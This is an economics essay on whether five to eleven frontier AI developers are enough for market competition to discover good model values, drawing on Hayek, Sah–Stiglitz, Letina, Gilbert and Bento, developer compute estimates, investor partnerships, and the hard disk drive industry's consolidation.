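# How many independent frontier AI developers competition needs to discover good model values

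## The discovery argument and the firms at the frontier

A frontier developer is a firm that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These firms decide how their models should behave when two reasonable aims conflict, and each decision affects millions of users. Some people who defend the firms' freedom to decide borrow an argument from economics that if firms try different things and users choose among them, everyone gradually learns which behaviour serves people well. This argument assumes many separate experiments, but training the strongest models costs so much that only about five to ten firms can do it, and it is unclear whether that is enough.

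How much competition can discover about good model values depends on the number of firms, their independence from one another and the variety of what they try, so these need separate treatment. Ten firms that answer to one investor may run fewer real experiments than three independent firms, and three firms that all happen to make the same choice run only one experiment.

### Model values and model specifications

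*Model values are the priorities a model shows when aims conflict. Suppose a user shares a business plan that they are plainly proud of but that has an obvious hole. A model that points out the hole at once ranks candour above comfort, while one that praises the idea and barely mentions the hole does the reverse. If an adult asks how to fast for ten days, a model may explain, with warnings, or decline and recommend a doctor, depending on how it weighs the user's freedom against caution. Thoughtful people disagree about both cases, so a method of learning the answer has some appeal over decreeing one.

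A *model specification* is a developer's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Training may not fully achieve what the developer intends, so a specification is only evidence of a model's values, and the test is how the model behaves. Specifications also help spread ideas, since a rival can read one and copy a passage that seems to work, or deliberately write the opposite.

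*Value discovery* means learning which model values serve people well by having firms try different ones and users choose among them. The case for it goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

### Hayek's discovery procedure

Hayek set out the idea in a 1968 lecture. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), he complained that economists had spent decades studying competition under assumptions that would make it useless. If everybody already knew what people wanted and how to supply it cheaply, rivalry would only waste effort, just as it would be pointless to hold a race, an examination or a poetry prize if the winner were known beforehand. Competition is useful, he argued, because it brings out facts that without it "would remain unknown or at least would not be used".

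It follows that nobody can predict the results of competition, and that competition, when it works, upsets somebody's plans. It also follows that nobody can measure how well it has worked in a particular case, since that would require the facts that people were competing to find. Hayek instead compared whole societies, and thought the history of civilisation had confirmed the advantages of competition. His lecture gives no formula for the right number of firms, and his argument implies that we should not expect one.

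The lecture does explain how a discovery spreads. People willing to experiment try a new procedure, and if it succeeds, others whose income depends on the market have to imitate it. Hayek called this a kind of impersonal coercion and suspected it explains much of the dislike of competing. The process fails where a majority can stop the few from experimenting.

Applied to model values, the procedure needs firms that try different values, users who can judge what they get and leave if they dislike it, and other firms that copy what worked. The number of firms mainly affects how many values get tried. Users can leave a bad model once there is one tolerable alternative, and a tenth adds little. Extra firms also don't help users judge answers on subjects where mistakes are hard to spot. A person notices a rude answer immediately but may never find out that a soothing answer about a lease or a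 lump was wrong. Copying, if anything, gets easier with fewer firms to watch. But a value that no firm tries produces no evidence, however well users choose, and five firms can try only a handful of different values at a time unless a single firm tries several.

Imitation also reduces the variety it depends on, because a firm that adopts the leader's manner stops testing its own. In the markets Hayek had in mind, new firms keep arriving to replace those that have stopped experimenting, but an industry that few can enter lacks this steady supply of newcomers.

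Hayek did not think that competition required many firms. In the reading of the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek on Competition*, a study from a British free-market think tank, the key is potential competition. A monopoly, or an oligopoly (a market with so few sellers that each must reckon with what the others do), may be efficient and inventive so long as outsiders can challenge it. This helps the case for a small AI industry less than it seems to. The threat of entry may well stop a firm from overcharging or from neglecting customers whose wishes it already knows. But an outsider who has not entered has not released a model, and users learn nothing about the values of a model that does not exist. Potential competition disciplines; actual trials are what inform. (Whether outsiders can still enter at all is a separate matter, on which the arrival of xAI and DeepSeek bears.)

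It is also unclear what a successful search would find. Hayek contrasted science, which looks for general facts, with competition, which discovers particular and often temporary circumstances. On his account, a market serves the many different aims of the people in it, and there is no single ranking of those aims by which to measure its overall success. Competition can then at best show which model values suit which users for now. The economist Ulrich Witt's *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) makes the related objection that, because the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, competition to innovate need not serve the common good, whatever its effect on costs and new opportunities. Even with more firms, a flattering model could still win users while leaving them worse off, and its sales would still not reflect harm to people who never use it.

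### Barnett on who shapes the values of AI

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that market forces and regulation will shape the values of future AI more than its developers' own values will. The claim assumes that engineers solve the technical problem of alignment, which is getting a model to pursue the aims its developers give it.

Barnett doubts that there will in any meaningful sense be a "first" artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level ability. This challenges the prediction that commercial chatbots will follow the market only until one team builds such a system and gives it whatever values the team chooses. If capabilities increase gradually, the firm selling each new system will face customers and laws, just as firms do now. Companies that ignore their customers generally lose to companies that cater to them. In Barnett's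 view, these pressures had already shaped products such as GPT-4, and Barnett sees no strong reason to think they will stop.

The argument has an exception. Training and running AI models bring large economies of scale, so a few firms may come to do nearly all of it, and competition would then be less able to unseat a leader. In the extreme case, a government monopolises development. Developers may also become rich enough to gain disproportionate political and social power. Barnett sees these as reasons to care somewhat about the morals of AI developers, though not to treat them as the main influence, and recommends paying less attention to the virtues of individual chief executives and more to market structure and institutions. This view may be too relaxed even if the incremental picture is right, because AI may shift power towards the firms that build it faster than customers or legislators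 can respond.

Barnett's claim is easily confused with Hayek's, but they address different questions. Barnett explains who decides what values models have, namely customers and lawmakers through the pressure they put on firms, whereas Hayek explained how anyone discovers something new. The two fit together awkwardly. If the pressure were as strong as Barnett supposes, every firm would have to offer roughly what customers already ask for, and none would have much room to try a model that customers had not yet learned to want. If the pressure is weak, developers have that room, but the values on offer then reflect their own tastes, and bad choices can survive for years. Discovery needs enough competition to punish failures, but also enough freedom for firms to risk them. Concentration gives firms more of that freedom but leaves fewer of them to experiment, so the discovery argument is weakest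 in concentrated markets, which Barnett sets aside as an exception.

### Counting the frontier developers

Those circumstances are close to the present ones. The five developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 were all American, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX acquired). The estimates below are for the end of 2025, come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and are given in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

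| Developer | Computing power (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
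| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Its parent, SpaceX |

The middle of the ranking is uncertain. Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their computing goes to frontier AI and how much to advertising and recommendation systems, so Epoch had to estimate the split from limited evidence. Google DeepMind could have had more computing than OpenAI or about as little as Meta's laboratory. There may also be a sixth or seventh contender, because the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier work is largely unknown, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

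Computing power is only one way to qualify. Epoch AI also counts developers with fewer resources if their models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. The most often named are DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on a cyber-capability index in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months before. Whether half a year behind counts as "at or near" the frontier is partly a matter of judgment. A strict count gives five developers. Including the six leading Chinese firms gives eleven, though a demanding capability test might exclude some of those.

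The cost of joining them is rising fast. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Yearly spending is a better guide to the barrier to entry than the cost of a single training run, because developers also pay for many experiments that never become products. But it overstates the cost of training, because it includes running the models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing spending in 2025, some $8 billion, went to research and development, which had a total budget of $19 billion. A newcomer without its own chips also starts with higher costs than Google, which probably pays less than half as much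 as OpenAI for the same computing because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

Data are a second barrier. Josef Drexl and Daria Kim, competition-law scholars at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, explain in their research summary *AI Innovation Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2026) that frontier models require large amounts of digital data as well as computing and capital, and that developers then improve their models with data from use. A firm with many users sees more of what goes wrong and can fix more of it, which attracts more users. This loop matters even more for value discovery, because developers would also look to usage data to learn which values people prefer.

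### The effective number of firms

A count of five or eleven treats giants and dwarfs alike. Economists often prefer the *effective number of firms*, which is one divided by the sum of squared market shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one firm's share, written as a fraction. Squaring shrinks small shares much more than large ones, so small firms add little to the sum. Five equal firms have shares of 0.2 each, so the squares add up to 0.2 and the effective number is five. If the shares are instead 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent, the squares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.275, and one divided by 0.275 is about 3.6, so this five-firm market is as concentrated as one with about 3.6 equal firms.

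The five developers in the table have an effective number of about 4.5 by computing power, so they are fairly evenly matched. Growth in 2026 may not change this much. If OpenAI and Anthropic each quadruple their computing power while the other three triple theirs, the effective number falls to 4.3. Those rates are close to what Epoch AI expected for the two leaders and for the world as a whole.

The field looks narrower when measured by revenue. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI. If we assume for simplicity that revenue is split equally within each national group, the effective number of firms among these eight is 2.4, compared with 2 for the American firms alone.

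For value discovery, though, the measure understates what small firms contribute. Antitrust lawyers weight firms by size because a small seller can do little to restrain a large one's prices. But a trial of unusual model values is informative if enough people use the model to show how it turns out, and a million users are enough for most questions. A developer with 5 percent of the market may therefore contribute a full experiment. Size matters afterwards, when a large rival has to decide whether the small firm's success is worth copying. A rival that has lost few customers may not bother.

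### Partnerships and independence

An independent developer chooses its models' values without direction from a rival, an investor, or a supplier it shares with rivals. If one cloud company could veto the choices of three developers, they would be closer to one experiment than three, whatever their market shares.

Frontier models come either from large technology companies or from smaller developers that get money and computing through partnerships with those companies. Drexl and Kim cite Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, and Google's with Anthropic. Critics have called such agreements mergers in disguise, but the contracts are confidential, so outsiders find the charge hard to assess. *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, notes that the public learns little about the terms even when authorities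 have seen them. The institute sees a risk that a company supplying computing, data or money will attach conditions that narrow the developer's choices.

Drexl and Kim draw on Hayek to argue that if competition in innovation is a way of finding things out, the law should protect a dependent firm's freedom to design and pursue its own strategy, even without a merger. They apply this to licensing, asking whether a partnership that leads a developer to stop releasing its models openly could break competition law. They want to protect the developer's freedom to choose, and do not assume that open release is always better. Model values are as much a part of a developer's strategy as its licences, so the same reasoning applies to them. Because ordinary enforcement often comes too late, Drexl and Kim also want a reform of the European Union's Digital Markets Act and perhaps a new legal instrument.

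The decisions they criticise come from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which found that Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral did not qualify for review under merger rules. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) relies on a distinction in British law between the ability to materially influence a company's policy and the ability to control it. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, had been its exclusive supplier of computing, and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property, but it could not appoint directors, and OpenAI decided for itself which models to develop. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. Because Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, there was no change in its level of control that the CMA could still review. The CMA said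 expressly that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raises no competition concerns.

So the decision settles a question of jurisdiction but leaves OpenAI's independence rather open. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's position on five critical inputs, which the published text redacts, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used this potential leverage. The CMA had opened its inquiry after the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and it later offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. Altman was back in charge of OpenAI on 21 November, and most of the board was leaving. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, may therefore have helped decide who would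 run OpenAI and have the final say over its models' values.

Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) argues that OpenAI's early reliance on Microsoft's machines raised justified concerns about its ability to depart from Microsoft's interests. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft gave up most of its exclusivity over new capacity in January 2025, and OpenAI now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google.

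Anthropic limits its investors' voting power more strictly. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the stakes the two companies were projected to hold after Anthropic's share offering of November 2026. Their shares generally carry no votes, so no cloud partner can vote to rewrite Anthropic's constitution for its models. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the directors.

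Each of the five developers in the table does have commercial ties to rivals, either buying computing from a rival's parent company or belonging to a company that sells it to rivals. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of one data centre near Memphis and part of another, according to Epoch AI. Google sells computing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and has a deal to rent chips from SpaceX.

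These ties give suppliers the means to press a developer, but they are not evidence that suppliers have done so over model values. A supplier with tens of billions of dollars at stake in a customer's growth has good reason not to interfere with the customer's product, and a developer with several suppliers can resist pressure from one by turning to another. The more likely danger is that developers avoid unusual models without being asked. Many business customers buy the leading developers' models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a developer that expects these companies to dislike an unusual model has a reason not to build it. Rivals that sell through the same marketplaces have the same reason, so they may all drop the same experiment.

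## The Sah–Stiglitz theorem: when the number of firms does not matter

Five developers can run more than five experiments if some of them run several at once. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz found conditions under which an industry whose firms can do this pursues the same number of research projects whether it has two firms or two hundred. If the result carried over to model values, it would hardly matter for value discovery that so few firms can afford to train frontier models. But the result depends on a particular kind of competition. Under other kinds, adding firms can either increase or reduce the number of projects.

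### A prize for the only success

Several earlier models of research races allowed each firm only one project, so more firms automatically meant more projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, let each firm run any number of projects. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, give a compact version of the model and then change its assumptions one at a time. They study R&D diversity, the total number of distinct research paths that the firms in a market pursue.

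Several firms sell an identical product at the same unit cost. Each can pay for research projects that might reduce that cost to a known lower level. A failed project leaves the cost unchanged. Projects succeed or fail independently, and there are so many possible projects that two firms never pick the same one. Firms keep their methods secret, so nobody can copy a success, but a rival may reach the same low cost by a different method.

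After the research, the firms compete on price. A firm that alone has succeeded can undercut the rest and take the whole market at a profit. If two or more have succeeded, they undercut each other until none of them earns anything, and the same happens if nobody has succeeded. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Four symbols are enough to describe the outcome:

- ρ (rho) is the probability that any one project succeeds.
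- π is the profit of a firm that is the only one to succeed.
- m is the cost of one project.
- K is the number of projects that all the firms run between them.

Suppose the industry already has K − 1 projects and a firm is considering one more. The new project earns money only if it succeeds and all the others fail. If another of the firm's own projects succeeds, the firm already has the low cost and gains nothing from a second way of reaching it. If a rival's project succeeds, price competition wipes out the profit. The new project succeeds with probability ρ, and the others all fail with probability (1 − ρ)^(K−1), so it is worth running if

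ρ(1 − ρ)^(K−1) π ≥ m

The industry stops at the largest K that meets this condition. The condition does not depend on the number of firms, because another success removes the value of a firm's extra project whether that success is the firm's own or a rival's.

If π = 100, ρ = 0.1 and m = 5, the first project has an expected return of 0.1 × 100 = 10. The second returns 9, because there is a 10 percent chance that the first succeeds and makes it worthless, and the third returns 8.1. The seventh returns 5.31, which still covers its cost of 5. An eighth would return 4.78, so no firm runs it. Two firms might split the seven projects four and three. Among ten firms, seven might run one each while three do no research. Either way, the industry has a 52 percent chance of at least one success.

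The split of projects among firms still matters to buyers, because prices fall only if two different firms succeed. The chance of that is about 15 percent with seven firms running one project each, and about 9 percent with two firms running four and three. The comparison also has to start at two firms, because a monopolist already earns a profit on its old product and so gains less from success than a firm that was earning nothing.

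The number of projects depends instead on the prize, π, and the cost of a trial, m. Doubling π to 200 raises the total from seven to fourteen, and so does halving m. If m doubles to 10, only one project remains. On these assumptions, a regulator who wanted more experiments would do better to make each one cheaper than to add firms.

### Other kinds of competition

Sah and Stiglitz thought their result fairly general. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the ‘Invariance of Market Innovation’*, disputed that its strong form holds in a wide range of situations, and Farrell and colleagues show when it fails. The result requires that a success be worth nothing if anyone else also succeeds, and that a sole success be worth the same regardless of the number of rivals. Few real markets meet both conditions. For example, two drug companies with rival treatments for one disease usually both make money.

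The extreme opposite of a price war is a cartel whose members agree on a price but still compete in research. In Farrell and colleagues' example, customers buy a fixed quantity and the members share the sales equally. A member that lowers its cost saves money on its own share of output, whether or not the others lower theirs. Let S be the saving if the whole industry produced its output at the lower cost, and n the number of firms. A firm's kth project is worth running if ρ(1 − ρ)^(k−1) S/n ≥ m. This differs from the earlier condition in that k counts only the firm's own projects and the prize, S/n, shrinks as the cartel grows.

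With S = 1,000 and the same ρ and m as before, the condition gives these figures:

| Firms in the cartel | Projects per firm | Total projects | Chance that a given firm reaches the low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 95% |
| 2 | 22 | 44 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 52% |
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 27% |

R&D diversity rises and then falls as the number of firms grows, but the economy does best with a single firm, even when ten would run more than twice as many projects. At least one of the ten is almost certain to find the cheaper method, but any firm that finds it keeps it to itself, so on average about half of the output still comes from firms using the old one. Farrell and colleagues prove that in this kind of cartel, expected welfare never rises with the number of firms. The number of experiments can therefore be a misleading guide to welfare if successes do not spread between firms.

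Between the price war and the cartel lies Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Farrell and colleagues work an example in which the price is 80 minus the total quantity (A = 80 and b = 1 in their notation). Unit cost is 10 before a success and 6 after one, and ρ is again 0.1 and m is 5. They allow fractions of a project. Solving their equations gives approximately the following totals:

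| Firms | Projects per firm | Total projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 23.4 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 11.9 |

The total number of projects peaks at four firms. Each additional firm takes some of the others' sales, and a firm that sells less gains less from a lower unit cost, so it does less research. But a firm can now profit from success even when a rival also succeeds, so every newcomer has a reason to try. Up to four firms, newcomers add more projects than existing firms drop.

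Expected welfare peaks later, at six firms. When the number of firms rises from four to six, the economy loses about one project and average production costs rise, but the extra competition lowers prices enough to make up for both. With more than six firms, prices no longer fall enough to offset the losses.

These figures come from one set of invented parameters, and a larger market or a cheaper project would move both peaks, so they are not estimates for the frontier, which has about five developers. The example shows that the best number of firms for experiments can differ from the best number for users, and that either can be small.

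Patents can also increase variety. If the first firm to succeed on a path can shut others out of it, a firm that expects to win on one path has a motive to win on the other too, to keep rivals away. Farrell and colleagues show that this can produce more diversity than is best for society. No one holds a patent on a model value such as candour, so AI developers don't have this motive to run more experiments.

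The theorem also assumes that a firm is a single decision-maker that will run any worthwhile project. Layers of management can change which projects survive, and how many. *Shedding Some Light on the Dark Matter of Competition*, a review of management research from Competition Policy International, concludes that authorities cannot presume that a merged firm will maintain the variety that the two firms supplied separately.

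### Variety and duplication

Sah and Stiglitz assumed an unlimited supply of equally good projects. When the supply is limited and some approaches cost more than others, many firms choose the same cheap ones. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models a market in which exactly one approach will work and each is equally likely to be the right one. Every firm that chose the right approach gets the innovation, and the other firms can no longer compete.

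Suppose three firms can pursue any of ten approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of being the right one. A sole innovator earns 300, two innovators earn 100 each, and three earn 50 each. If nobody innovates, each firm earns 20 from the old product. If an approach costs 4, all three firms pursue it, because even the third to join expects to earn 5. If it costs 8, two firms pursue it. If it costs 25, one firm pursues it, because success would raise its earnings from 20 to 300, and a 10 percent chance of that gain is worth 28. If it costs 40, no firm pursues it.

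Now suppose that two of the firms merge and the two remaining firms earn 60 each on the old product because competition is softer. The cheapest approach then has two developers instead of three. No firm develops the approach that costs 25, because a sole innovator would now gain only 240, and the expected gain of 24 is less than the cost. The merger reduces both the variety of approaches and the duplication of effort.

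Letina proves that this pattern holds generally, provided the merger does not lower research costs. In the model, reducing the number of firms never increases variety or duplication. Tougher competition among a fixed number of firms raises variety but reduces duplication, because it makes succeeding alongside a rival less profitable. Duplication has some social value because it leaves several firms able to sell the new product. Letina also finds that in a large class of markets with identical products, firms always explore too few approaches to lowering costs.

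Antitrust enforcers have acted on this concern before. In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have reduced the Department of Defense's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. According to Letina, officials mainly feared that two firms would try fewer approaches than three. They were less worried about the amount of money for research, because most of it came from the Department of Defense.

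Gilbert's *Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity* (2019) again assumes that all projects have the same chance of success, and lets firms run any number of them. In this model, mergers often but not always reduce the total number of projects, and the effect shrinks rapidly as the number of rivals grows. The Cournot table suggests why. A second firm adds nearly eight projects, a third adds four, a fourth adds fewer than two, and a fifth adds none, because each new firm enters a market where others already run most of the projects worth running.

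Gilbert's 2019 paper has two qualifications that bear on AI. A merger can do serious harm if an innovation would threaten the merging firms' large existing profits. But if each firm learns a great deal from the others' discoveries, a merger can increase research and leave consumers better off.

Gilbert (2018), in *Five Not So Easy Pieces to Make Antitrust Work for Innovation*, warns against drawing conclusions about the number of firms from results about mergers. A merger changes only incentives, because the merged company keeps both firms' laboratories and staff, whereas the industry also loses research capacity when a competitor disappears. If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its trained staff might scatter among its rivals or leave the field, and models of mergers do not cover this. Gilbert adds that most of the recent theory assumes identical firms and only two periods, and that nobody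 had validated it with data. The hard disk drive industry, which shrank from about a dozen firms to three, offers a rare chance to test the theory.

Counting projects also ignores what kind they are. *R&D Portfolio and Market Structure* (Kwon 2010) models firms that compete for several patents at once and divide their resources among different kinds of research. These firms invest too little in both risky research and basic research, even when nobody can imitate them. As the market becomes more competitive, they shift towards risky research but further away from basic research. By analogy, a more competitive AI industry might produce more unusual chatbots and fewer long studies of how chatbots affect people. This is a conjecture, because Kwon's model is about firms racing for patents.

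### Bento's model of discovery

In all of these models, firms know what success would look like. Bento (2014) borrowed Hayek's title, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, and tried to model some of Hayek's argument mathematically. In Bento's model, firms do not know which direction of innovation is best until they have tried it. The more firms try, the better the best result is likely to be.

Bento's 2007 master's project, an early version of the model, uses cars to explain where the uncertainty comes from. Buyers care about comfort, safety, looks and durability, and how much they care about each depends on what else they can buy. A manufacturer has to guess which improvement buyers will value most, and finds out only after paying to develop and launch it. In the model, the firm with the best result then takes the market and charges a price equal to its closest competitor's cost.

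Competition reduces the profit that a firm can expect from innovating, so beyond some point each firm does less research. Bento names this effect after Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms innovate in the hope of temporary market power. But competition also increases the number of directions that firms try. In Bento's model, research per firm first rises and then falls as competition increases, but industry growth keeps rising because the additional directions outweigh the fall in research per firm.

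The benefit of more attempts tapers off quickly if the value of each direction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. The expected value of the best of n independent attempts is then 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 50 for one attempt, 66.7 for two, 83.3 for five and 91.7 for eleven. Going from the five largest developers to a wider count of eleven would therefore add about eight points, half of what the second attempt added. This result depends heavily on the assumption that values spread evenly up to a ceiling. If a few directions were enormously better than all the rest, the sixth through eleventh attempts would add much more.

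Bento also finds that antitrust policy reduces growth, even though competition increases it. Both can be true because the number of competitors in the model is itself an outcome. Firms enter in the hope of earning something, so a policy that lowers the winner's earnings can also reduce the number of firms that try. For AI, this implies that forcing a market to look competitive would not necessarily produce more experiments.

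The Mises Institute, an American organisation that promotes the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, published a commentary on the paper. The commentary, *Competition Is a Discovery Procedure*, praises Bento for giving Hayek's phrase some definite content, but points out that drawing from a known range of possibilities is more limited than the discovery Hayek had in mind, in which people may not know what the possibilities are until somebody thinks of one. It also notes that one large firm may make several independent judgments, although its projects eventually face the same hierarchy and budget.

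### From lower costs to model values

In AI, a project can be a model with a particular set of values, which succeeds if those values suit people and win users. The most encouraging part of the theorem carries over well. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but changing the manner of an existing model costs far less. This means that m, from the first example, is small for a firm already at the frontier, and the theorem predicts many trials when m is small. The expense that limits the number of developers therefore does not by itself limit the number of trials.

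The reasoning is weaker when users want different things. Every producer benefits from lower costs, but some users want blunt advice and others want gentle advice. Farrell and colleagues consider only cheaper ways of making a fixed product, so as not to confuse the value of trying several routes to one goal with the value of offering several products. For product variety, they refer to a separate literature, which has found that a monopolist may offer more or less variety than is ideal.

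When users' tastes vary, a second success has value, so the invariance no longer holds exactly. A gentle model can win users even after a blunt one has succeeded. But a project must still be expected to cover its cost, which puts minorities at a disadvantage. Suppose the market is again worth 100, with ρ = 0.1 and m = 5, but 60 of it comes from users who need one kind of model and 40 from users who need another. The larger group's market justifies two projects. For the smaller group, even the first project has an expected return of 4 and a cost of 5, so nobody runs it, however many firms there are. If the cost of a trial falls to 1, the larger group gets eighteen projects and the smaller group gets fourteen, so reducing the cost of trials helps a neglected group more than adding another large developer would.

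Copying changes the result more. Sah and Stiglitz's firms keep their methods secret and Letina's firms learn nothing from one another, but anyone who talks to a chatbot can observe its manner. Suppose that every developer can immediately copy a successful set of values, and that they all share the gain S equally. A successful project then earns its owner only S/n, and one success anywhere makes further projects pointless. The condition is the same as for the cartel, except that it now gives the industry total instead of the number for each firm. With S = 1,000, one firm runs 29 projects, two firms run 22 in total, ten run seven and fifteen run three.

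So free copying can reverse the discovery argument, because adding firms can lead to fewer experiments. It also removes the waste that made the cartel inefficient, because each success now reaches every user. Gilbert's finding that mergers can help where firms learn a lot from each other has a similar basis. Bento is still right that the best of many attempts is better than the best of a few, but firms have less reason to make the attempts. Kwon found the bias against risky and basic research even without imitation, and there is little reason to expect copying to remove it.

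Real developers fall somewhere between secrecy and instant copying. A rival can see what has changed on the day a new model comes out, but not whether users are staying, or why, because the firm that ran the trial holds those data. The rival may need months to be sure that a change is worth copying. During those months the innovator can win customers and a reputation, and this head start is most of its reward for experimenting. A large developer with many loyal users may need less of a head start to make a trial worthwhile, which is one way concentration could help.

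Firms in Sah and Stiglitz's model also have a strong reason to differ from one another, which AI developers may lack. A price war makes a project worthless whenever a rival's also succeeds, so each firm wants projects that will work when its rivals' fail. But chatbot developers can all prosper with similar products. A firm may keep its customers by resembling the leader, and it risks losing them if it tries something strange. Even if five firms ran as many trials as fifty, many of those trials could be near copies, and the formula for K would count each of them in full.

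Failure is also less damaging for an AI developer, which can usually restore a model's old manner if the new one annoys people and go on selling. *Mergers and R&D Investment* (Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2026) shows that when firms that fail at innovation still earn something, a merger may raise or lower research effort, depending on such things as the cost of research and how innovative the firms were beforehand. The paper is about how hard firms try rather than how many approaches they explore, but it is a reason not to treat Letina's result on mergers as a law.

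Another difficulty is that firms measure success by profit. *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2019) models firms that divide their effort between two projects, one more profitable than the other. Competing firms put too much effort into the more profitable project because each ignores the sales it takes from the others. A merger shifts some effort to the less profitable one. Consumers gain from this shift if the less profitable project is the one whose benefits go mostly to them rather than to firms, and lose if the more profitable project is.

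Flattery and candour could easily fit this pattern. If flattery earns more, and candour does users more good than developers can charge for, additional competitors will mostly pursue flattery, and developers in a more concentrated industry might put slightly more effort into candour. The paper does not study chatbots, and nobody has shown that their economics fits this pattern.

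## The hard disk drive industry: from a dozen firms to three

In 1996, about a dozen companies made hard disk drives, which store data on spinning magnetic disks. By 2016, only Western Digital, Seagate and Toshiba were left. Theorists of research diversity can only model such a consolidation, but economists had twenty years of records of this one. Igami and Uetake (2020) used those records in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* to study how far regulators should let an industry shrink when its firms compete by innovating.

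According to Igami and Uetake's draft of December 2015, the number of hard disk drive makers tripled in the decade after 1976, as personal computers created a mass market, and then fell as weaker firms went bankrupt. Nine remained at the end of the century, and six mergers reduced them to three. Maxtor bought Quantum in 2001, Hitachi bought IBM's drive business in 2002, Seagate bought Maxtor in 2006, and Toshiba bought Fujitsu's drive business in 2009. Seagate then bought Samsung's drive business in 2011, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in 2012. The concentration index in Igami and Uetake's 2019 slides implies that the effective number of firms fell from about 4.1 in 2011 to 2.6 in 2013.

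Demand for drives kept growing until at least 2011, so falling sales do not explain most of the consolidation. The more likely cause is the rising cost of research. Much of this cost is sunk, meaning a firm cannot recover it if it leaves the market. Frontier AI developers also face rising research costs, many of them sunk.

People in the industry gave Igami and Uetake two accounts of the mergers. Reggie Murray, who founded a drive maker called Ministor, said that firms mostly merged to kill competitors, because buying them cost less than competing with them. Currie Munce of Hitachi's drive subsidiary said that progress had become so hard that the industry needed to pool its talent. The motive matters for discovery because a buyer may continue a rival's experiments if it wants the rival's engineers, but has no reason to if it just wants the rival gone.

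### Estimating the effect of the number of firms

Comparing years with many firms to years with few would not isolate the effect of competition. Drive makers sell worldwide, so there is no second market for comparison. Firms that innovate well also push others out, and a firm's willingness to invest depends partly on whether it expects to sell itself to a rival later. Igami and Uetake therefore built a model of the firms' decisions and fitted it to the industry's history. They explain the steps in a draft with the same title (Igami and Uetake 2016).

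They first use quarterly sales and prices to estimate how much more storage customers buy when a gigabyte gets cheaper. They then infer each firm's production cost from its market share, since firms with lower costs sell more under Cournot competition. From these two estimates, they calculate the profit any firm would earn in any month against any set of rivals.

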